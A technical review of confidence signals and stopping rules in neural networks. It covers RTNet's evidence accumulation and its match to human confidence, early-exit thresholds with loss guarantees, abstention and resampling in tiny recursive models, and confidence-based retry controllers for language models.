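An ordinary image classifier does the same amount of computation on every image and always gives the same answer to the same image. People vary in both respects. Rafiei, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024), in *The neural network RTNet exhibits the signatures of human perceptual decision-making*, built a network that varies too. RTNet combines a classifier whose weights are random with a counter that adds up evidence:

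1. Training gives each weight a probability distribution instead of a single value.
2. At each time step, the network draws a new set of weights and passes the image through all its layers. This gives a noisy amount of evidence for each class.
3. The counter adds this evidence to a running total for each class.
4. The process stops when any total reaches a preset bound. That class is the answer, and the number of passes is the response time.

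Suppose the network sees a poorly written 3 and the bound is 3.0. With invented numbers, and leaving out the other digits, the passes might run as follows:

| Pass | Evidence for "3" | Evidence for "5" | Total for "3" | Total for "5" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.4 | 2.6 |

RTNet answers "3" after four passes, with a gap of 0.8 between the totals. A lower bound of 1.6 would have stopped it after two passes with the wrong answer, "5". On a clearly written 3, two passes might give totals of 3.1 and 0.3. The bound keeps the winning total about the same as before, but the gap is now 2.8. Slow answers tend to have smaller gaps because the competing class has had more time to accumulate evidence. A confidence rule based on the gap would therefore make slow answers less confident without measuring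 time. For the same reason, a correlation between people's response times and confidence does not by itself show that people use time as a cue.

According to the dissertation *Explaining Features of Simple Human Decisions Using Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022), RTNet reproduces many features of human decisions. Its answers vary from one presentation to the next, its response times have a long tail of slow answers, and it is less accurate and less confident on harder images. For individual images it had not seen before, its response times, accuracy and confidence correlated with those of 60 people.

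RTNet and the recurrent networks are slow for different reasons. RTNet repeats essentially the same computation to average out noise. In the networks of Spoerer and colleagues, each step builds on the one before, so a slow answer means that the image needed deeper processing. Spoerer and colleagues object that an ordinary network does not inherently need a separate counter. However, RTNet's random weights explain why the same image can produce different answers, although people are even less consistent than RTNet.

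### Matches that depend on fitting

A match between a network and people is less impressive when the researchers fitted the network to the human data it matches. Spoerer and colleagues fitted the stopping threshold to human response times. For RTNet, Rafiei and colleagues adjusted the image noise and the bound to match people's average accuracy, so the match on accuracy in the fitted conditions is partly built in. The match on individual images is stronger evidence. *RTify*, a 2024 method, goes further and trains recurrent networks to match human response times directly. Another version of the method learns the best balance of speed and accuracy without human data, and reportedly still accounts well for human response times.

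Models can reproduce some patterns in human response times without being fitted to human data. *Inferring response times of perceptual decisions with Poisson variational autoencoders* (Johnson, Krouglova and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that turns an image of a digit into random spikes, like those of nerve cells, and stops when the entropy of its current estimate falls below a threshold. Its response times had a long tail of slow answers and grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of possible digits, as human times do. Lower thresholds made it slower and more accurate. Since models as different as this one and RTNet produce such patterns, the patterns are weak evidence for any particular mechanism.

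Predicting confidence is a harder test of a network if it has been fitted only to response times and accuracy. In *Nonlinear neural network dynamics accounts for human confidence*, Berlemont, Martin and colleagues (2020) used a network with two competing groups of simulated nerve cells, one for each answer. They fitted it to the average response times and accuracy of each of six people, allowing separately for time spent on anything other than the decision. They then took the difference in activity between the two groups at the moment of decision as the network's confidence, and matched its overall distribution to that of the person's ratings.

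The network reproduced how each person's speed and accuracy changed with confidence. It also reproduced people's tendency to answer faster after a confident decision than after an unsure one, although Berlemont and colleagues had not fitted this effect. In the network, the effect comes from activity left over from the previous decision.

### Seven rules for confidence

Many confidence rules are equivalent when a task has only two possible answers, so *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation* (Shekhar, Fung and colleagues, 2025) used a task with eight. Sixty people saw noisy handwritten digits from 1 to 8 for 300 milliseconds each, chose a digit and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The images were either easy or hard, and the instructions stressed speed in some blocks and accuracy in others.

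Shekhar and colleagues gave RTNet the same images and calculated its confidence in seven ways from its totals, $z$, at the moment it answered. Three rules use the totals directly. The other four first convert them into probabilities, $p$, by comparing them with the totals that each digit typically produces. The last column gives each rule's average disadvantage on the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a measure of how badly a model fits, relative to the best rule:

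| Rule | Confidence | AIC points behind the best |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in evidence | highest $z$ minus second-highest $z$ | 0 |
| Lead over the average | $p$ of the answer minus the mean of the other seven | 11.6 |
| Gap in probability | $p$ of the answer minus the next-highest $p$ | 15.7 |
| Entropy | minus the entropy of $p$ | 22.4 |
| Evidence for the answer | highest $z$ | 58.7 |
| Softmax | highest softmax probability of $z$ | 69.8 |
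| Probability of the answer | $p$ of the answer | 80.6 |

Each rule had three adjustable cut-offs per person, which turned its values into ratings from 1 to 4. Because all the rules had the same number of adjustable parameters, a difference of $d$ points means that the better rule made the person's ratings $e^{d/2}$ times as probable. This factor is about 340 for the best rule compared with the second-best.

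Because of the cut-offs, only the order in which a rule ranks the answers affects its fit. This makes the poor result for softmax more specific than it looks. If $c$ is the chosen class, its softmax probability is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq c} e^{-(z_c - z_j)}}$$

With two classes, softmax confidence depends only on the gap between the two totals and ranks answers in the same order, so the two rules would fit equally well. With eight, it also depends on the other six totals. Suppose the top two totals are 5 and 3, a gap of 2. Softmax gives 0.85 if the other six are all 0, but 0.51 if they are all 3. Human confidence in this experiment matched the gap better than it matched softmax, as if people mostly ignored the less likely digits.

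The rule that used only the evidence for the chosen digit also did badly. This may be partly because the bound leaves the winning total little room to vary, so the total mostly reflects where the bound is. RTNet's bound was 3 when speed mattered and 6 when accuracy did, and the rule predicted average confidence ratings of 2.94 and 3.77. People's ratings were almost the same in the two conditions, at 3.31 and 3.33. All seven rules predicted too large a difference to some degree, including the rule based on the gap in evidence, which predicted 3.16 and 3.58. Shekhar and colleagues suspect that their speed instructions had too little effect, because earlier studies found higher confidence when people focused on accuracy.

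The gap in evidence was the best rule overall, but the two runners-up reproduced the effects of difficulty about as well. All the results also depend on RTNet being a good model of people's choices. When Shekhar and colleagues tried four of the rules in other networks, the fits were far worse. The cascaded network, which did best on the speed–accuracy benchmark, had the worst fit, more than 3,200 points behind. They attribute its poor fit to its failure to match people's choices, so a network's similarity to people depends heavily on the test.

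None of the seven rules includes elapsed time, so the study can't show whether people use it in addition to the gap. Confidence in wrong answers suggests that the role of time may differ between tasks. In the digit experiment, people were slightly less confident in their errors on easy images than on hard ones. In the 2016 motion study, three of the four people were more confident in their errors when the motion was strong. One would expect this if strong motion led to quick decisions and people took speed as a sign of being right.

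A rule that matches human confidence need not be the best guide to a network's errors, because people's ratings contain mistakes and a rule that fits them well will reproduce some of them. Shekhar and colleagues describe the gap in evidence as a suboptimal computation whose advantage may be its simplicity. They expect softmax and entropy to be more informative about a network's own performance because these use the evidence for every class. But they compared the seven rules only with people's ratings, and did not test which one best separates RTNet's right answers from its wrong ones.

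## Stopping, abstaining and choosing with the signal

A network needs a rule for acting on its confidence score, and a poor rule can waste a good score. Designers usually set an exit threshold on held-out data, but this gives no guarantee about how much accuracy the network will lose on new inputs.

### Thresholds with a limit on the loss

Jazbec, Timans and colleagues, in *Fast yet Safe* (2024), choose the threshold $\tau$ to limit the gap between the early-exit network and the same network run in full:

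$$G(\tau) = P(\text{early answer wrong}) - P(\text{full network wrong})$$

On a single image the gap is 1 if stopping early replaces a right answer with a wrong one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a user will accept an average gap of 5% and has 100 labelled images for calibration. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the full network on the 100 images and record the answer and confidence at every exit.
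2. For each candidate threshold, work out where each image would have left, and average the gap over the images. Call this average $\hat G(\tau)$.
3. Test each threshold against a limit slightly stricter than 5%, because the 100 images may be unusually easy. With $n$ images and a permitted gap of $\varepsilon$, the condition is

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat G(\tau) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \varepsilon$$

4. Use the lowest threshold that passes. If none does, run the whole network every time.

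Here the condition requires $\hat G(\tau)$ to be at most 4.05%, so stopping early may lose a net four images, not five. This keeps the gap within 5% on average over the calibration sets the user might have drawn, but the gap can still exceed 5% for a particular set.

A stronger version keeps the gap within the limit with a set probability, such as 90%, by replacing the left side of the condition with an upper confidence bound on the true gap. If early exits could lose right answers but never gain them, the user could then accept at most one lost image in 100. Two would be too many because, under a binomial model, a true loss rate of 5% would produce two or fewer losses 12% of the time, more than the 10% allowed.

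Jazbec and colleagues tested both versions on ImageNet with four early-exit networks, 100 calibration images and a 5% limit. On average, the networks ran 61% fewer layers with the weaker guarantee and 46% fewer with the stronger one. The gap on new images stayed within the limit. The two versions differed less with 1,000 calibration images. The method also works without labels if the user counts disagreements with the full network instead of errors.

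The guarantee limits only the average loss in performance relative to the full network. If the full network is right 75% of the time, a 5% limit permits an accuracy of 70%, and one kind of image could account for most of the loss. The proofs also assume that average performance does not get worse from one exit to the next and that new inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration images.

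Bajpai and Hanawal (2025), in *Beyond Greedy Exits*, tested what happens when new inputs differ. They added noise to photographs that a model had to describe in words, and compared the fixed thresholds of Jazbec and colleagues with thresholds that adapt during use. The scores measure similarity to captions written by people:

| Noise level | Full model | Fixed threshold | Speed-up | Adaptive threshold | Speed-up |
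|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 145.8 | 140.3 | 1.38 | 142.9 | 1.72 |
| 0.1 | 142.5 | 134.3 | 1.47 | 139.7 | 1.70 |
| 0.5 | 133.2 | 126.4 | 1.54 | 130.5 | 1.77 |
| 1.0 | 128.6 | 116.9 | 1.68 | 125.5 | 1.81 |

With the fixed threshold, the model fell 4% short of its full score on clean images and 9% short on the noisiest. It also stopped earlier as the noise increased, even though its captions were getting worse.

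The adaptive method keeps ten candidate thresholds and tries one on each input. Its reward is the exit's confidence multiplied by a learned reliability score, minus a penalty for each layer used. Over time it favours the threshold with the highest average reward, and it needs no labels. However, its guarantee assumes that the reliability score, which is learned before deployment, is accurate. A shift in the data that made the score inaccurate would therefore also distort the choice of threshold. The compared methods differ in both the signal they use and how they set the threshold, so adaptation may not explain the whole advantage.

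### Returning to an earlier exit

An ordinary threshold rule returns the answer from the exit where it stops, even if an earlier exit had a better one. *T-TAMER* (Yang, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2025) proves that no rule with this restriction can guarantee that prediction loss and computation combined stay within any constant factor of the best possible.

Their proof uses only two exits. Suppose exit 1 always has a loss of 0.01, while exit 2 has a loss of 0 nine times out of ten and 0.1 otherwise. Exit 2 then also has an average loss of 0.01, so every stopping rule averages 0.01. An oracle that knew both losses in advance would use exit 1 only when exit 2's loss was 0.1, and would average 0.001. More generally, if exit 1 has a loss of $1/\alpha^2$ and exit 2 has a loss of $1/\alpha$ with probability $1/\alpha$ and 0 otherwise, every rule averages $1/\alpha^2$ and the oracle averages $1/\alpha^3$.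 The ratio between them is $\alpha$, which can be arbitrarily large. *Hold That Exit* (2025) states the same result and applies it explicitly to standard confidence thresholds.

The oracle is a very demanding comparison because no real rule knows the later costs. Yang and colleagues say that in their example the gap to the oracle can still be arbitrarily large when a rule may return to an earlier exit (recall). They therefore compare recall rules with the best rule that cannot see the future. Their proof that recall achieves the best trade-off uses this easier standard, so it doesn't show that recall closes the gap to the oracle.

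Recall can still help, because it makes continuing less risky. Suppose the best answer so far has a loss of 0.3. Running the next exit adds a compute penalty of 0.05, and its answer is equally likely to have a loss of 0.1 or 0.6. Without recall, continuing gives an average total of 0.05 + 0.35 = 0.40, so the network should stop. With recall, it can keep the old answer if the new one is worse, which lowers the average total to 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25, so it should continue.

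The best recall rule continues while the lowest loss so far is above a limit (0.2 in this example), then returns the answer with the lowest loss. Yang and colleagues calculate the limits backwards from the last exit, and each limit depends on the next exit and the latest loss.

The loss at an exit can't be computed without the right answer, so in practice confidence or another estimate has to replace it. A recall rule based on confidence would return to an early exit that was confidently wrong. On video images, Yang and colleagues cut the running time to 45% of the original while changing less than 7% of the full network's answers. In their main experiments they plot only the recall rule, so the results don't show how much it gains over a plain threshold.

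### Declining to answer

A system that abstains gives up coverage, the share of inputs it answers, to make fewer errors on the rest. The halting gate of the Tiny Recursive Model can serve this purpose because its training target is whether the whole answer is right. Illouz (2026), in *Resample the Answer*, ran the model for its standard 16 steps and accepted an answer only if the gate gave it at least an even chance of being right. The pencil puzzles in the table are five kinds of logic puzzle, including Sudoku:

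| Puzzles | Error rate on all puzzles | Coverage | Wrong answers accepted | Error rate on accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme | 14.1% | 86.0% | 1 of 860 | 0.1% |
| Pencil puzzles | 31.2% | 72.7% | 12 of 224 | 5.4% |

The gate rejected no right answers in either set. A person who took over the rejected pencil puzzles would receive 84, all of which the network had got wrong. Another 12 wrong answers would go through unreviewed. These counts come from one trained network for each set of puzzles. The gate does much worse on mazes, as described below.

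A system can also pass a case to a larger model. Jazbec and colleagues applied their method to a translation system in which a small language model drafts several tokens and a large one checks them together. If the two models' probabilities differ by more than a threshold, the system discards the draft from that point. With a threshold calibrated on 500 examples, the system ran faster, and the loss in translation quality stayed within the chosen limit. The signal is disagreement with the large model, so the large model must still check the text.

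Abstaining early would save more computation, but the first part of a trajectory may not contain the signal. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) examined this in language models that write out their reasoning. The signal was whether the entropy of the answer kept falling as the reasoning progressed. An earlier study had reported that grouping answers by only the first two changes in entropy gave 76% of the accuracy difference obtained from the full sequence. In the new study, this share ranged from −2% to 85% across eight combinations of model and mathematics test, and exceeded 76% in only one. In the worst case, the full sequence separated groups of answers whose accuracy differed by 49 percentage points, while the first two changes did not separate them at all.

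### Choosing between several runs

A looped network that starts from the same state gives the same answer every time, so rerunning it doesn't help. In *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model*, Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau (2026) add random noise to the model's working state at every step. They run the model up to 100 times on each puzzle and return the answer that the halting gate scores highest. Their method, PTRM, requires no retraining. On one puzzle that the ordinary model failed, 8 of 100 noisy runs found the solution.

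The table compares ways of choosing. The last column gives the share of puzzles on which at least one run was right, which is the most any way of choosing could achieve. N-Queens is the puzzle of placing chess queens so that none attacks another.

| Task | One run without noise | Most frequent answer | Highest gate score | Any run right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme | 87.3% | – | 98.8% | 99.1% |
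| Pencil puzzles | 81.2% | 86.2% | 94.6% | 96.0% |
| N-Queens, 16×16 | 48.1% | 43.1% | 75.5% | – |
| Hard mazes, any shortest route | 90.8% | 93.2% | 91.3% | 98.0% |

On the first three tasks, the gate can select a right answer even when right answers are rare. On N-Queens, a majority vote does worse than a single run because right answers are spread over many valid solutions, while wrong ones often coincide. On the mazes, noise produces many more right answers, but the gate cannot distinguish them from wrong ones, and a majority vote does better than the gate.

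Choosing the highest of many scores also makes a rare scoring mistake more likely to affect the choice. If the gate gave a high score to 1% of wrong answers, and its mistakes were independent, at least one of 100 wrong runs would get a high score 63% of the time. Strong noise may also produce states unlike those in training. On Sudoku-Extreme with 25 runs, raising the noise from 0.3 to 1.0 cut the accuracy of the gate's choices from 98.5% to 80.0%, while the majority vote's accuracy fell by less than four percentage points.

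Shi and colleagues found the same weakness in their 6,400-step runs of the Tiny Recursive Model. When they returned the answer from the step with the highest gate score, accuracy fell from the standard run's 91.6% to 85.1% on hard mazes, and from 72.8% to 67.7% on Tapa, a shading puzzle. A checker choosing from the same trajectories lost no accuracy on the mazes and reached 75.4% on Tapa, so the losses came from using the gate score to choose the answer.

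Changing the input instead of the state gave better results. The method restates the puzzle in an equivalent form, or adds a guess to it, and runs the model again. Without a checker, it reached 99.1% on the mazes and 86.7% on Tapa. The Tapa result rose to 95.9% when a checker chose the answer, so the method still failed to choose the correct answer on some puzzles where the search had found it.

Illouz used the gate to decide which puzzles to retry as well as which answer to keep. A puzzle whose answer the gate accepts gets no further computation. The others get new runs, one at a time, until the gate accepts an answer or the limit is reached. Costs are in multiples of the standard 16-step run:

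| Method | Sudoku-Extreme | Cost | Pencil puzzles | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard run | 85.9% | 1 | 68.8% | 1 |
| PTRM on every puzzle | 98.6% | 400 | 80.0% | 300 |
| PTRM on rejected puzzles | 98.5% | 8.7 | 82.1% | 42 |
| New answer state on rejected puzzles | 99.4% | 2.0 | 85.6% | 7.1 |

The two middle rows use the same noise and the same gate, so the large saving comes from the rule. Running PTRM on every pencil puzzle also left unsolved about 10 of the 212 that the standard run had solved, while retrying only the rejected puzzles lost none.

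The retry in the last row replaces the blank cells of the answer state with random values instead of adding noise to the working state. Illouz's explanation is that the network repeatedly recomputes its working state from the puzzle and the current answer, so noise in the working state tends to fade, while a wrong answer keeps steering the network back to the same failure. Illouz chose this kind of retry partly based on results on the same puzzles, which may make it look somewhat better than it is.

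### Signals that the system ignores

In all these methods, an outside rule connects the signal to an action. A system could instead learn to use its own signal, but training does not ensure that it will. *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration* (Xie, 2026) tested this with small simulated agents that search for food and avoid predators. Xie gave them three self-monitoring modules. One estimates confidence and surprise, one predicts the agent's internal state five steps ahead, and one adjusts how much the agent values later rewards.

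In the add-on design, the agents received the modules' outputs as optional extra inputs and ignored them. Confidence hardly varied, with a typical standard deviation of 0.0024 on a scale from 0 to 1, and artificially changing it by 0.5 had almost no effect on the agent's choice of action. Xie points out that the modules calculate their outputs from the agent's own internal state, so they add little information. The training loss also included no target for the confidence output, so nothing directly trained it to track the agent's chances of success.

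Xie then built the signals into the agent's decisions and learning. Low confidence increased exploration during training, surprise triggered an exchange of information between parts of the network, and the predicted internal state went directly into the choice of action. The table gives averages over 20 training runs in a changing environment:

| Agent | Food items eaten per death |
|---|---|
| Add-on modules | 0.90 |
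| Built-in modules | 1.08 |
| No self-monitoring | 1.03 |
| No self-monitoring, larger network | 1.18 |

Agents with built-in modules did better than agents with add-on modules by 0.62 standard deviations, though chance could explain the difference ($p = 0.06$). They did not do significantly better than agents with no modules, and a plain network of about the same total size had a higher average. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can ignore its monitoring modules, but no evidence that self-monitoring helped these agents.

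Large language models show a similar gap between monitoring and control. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, asked nine models to rate their chance of success before and after solving a problem. Higher ratings went with higher accuracy, but low confidence did not consistently change how long the models reasoned. This is compatible with Kumaran and colleagues' finding that confidence affects abstention, because their models had an explicit option to abstain.

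Cao and colleagues then added an outside controller. For each model, they used 100 separate problems to fit a rule that decides from the two ratings whether to accept an answer or try again. A new attempt receives the earlier answers, their ratings and the stated reasons for doubt, but not the earlier reasoning, which might lead it into the same mistake. If there are several attempts, a separate call to the model picks one. On 1,859 problems in science, programming and visual reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave these results:

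| Method | Accuracy | Average attempts | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 48.3% | 1.0 | $0.29 |
| Criticise and revise | 52.4% | 1.5 | $0.45 |
| Four attempts, then combine | 53.7% | 4.0 | $1.42 |
| Confidence controller | 56.9% | 2.4 | $0.78 |

The controller was more accurate than always making four attempts and used little more than half the compute. The confidence rule is only part of the reason, since the feedback probably improved the later attempts. With the controller, at least one attempt was right on 62.2% of problems, compared with 60.5% for four independent attempts, even though the controller made fewer attempts.

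The ratings were useful for deciding which problems to retry, but not for choosing between attempts at the same problem. They often varied little between those attempts and did not reliably identify the best answer, so Cao and colleagues hid them from the call that made the final choice.
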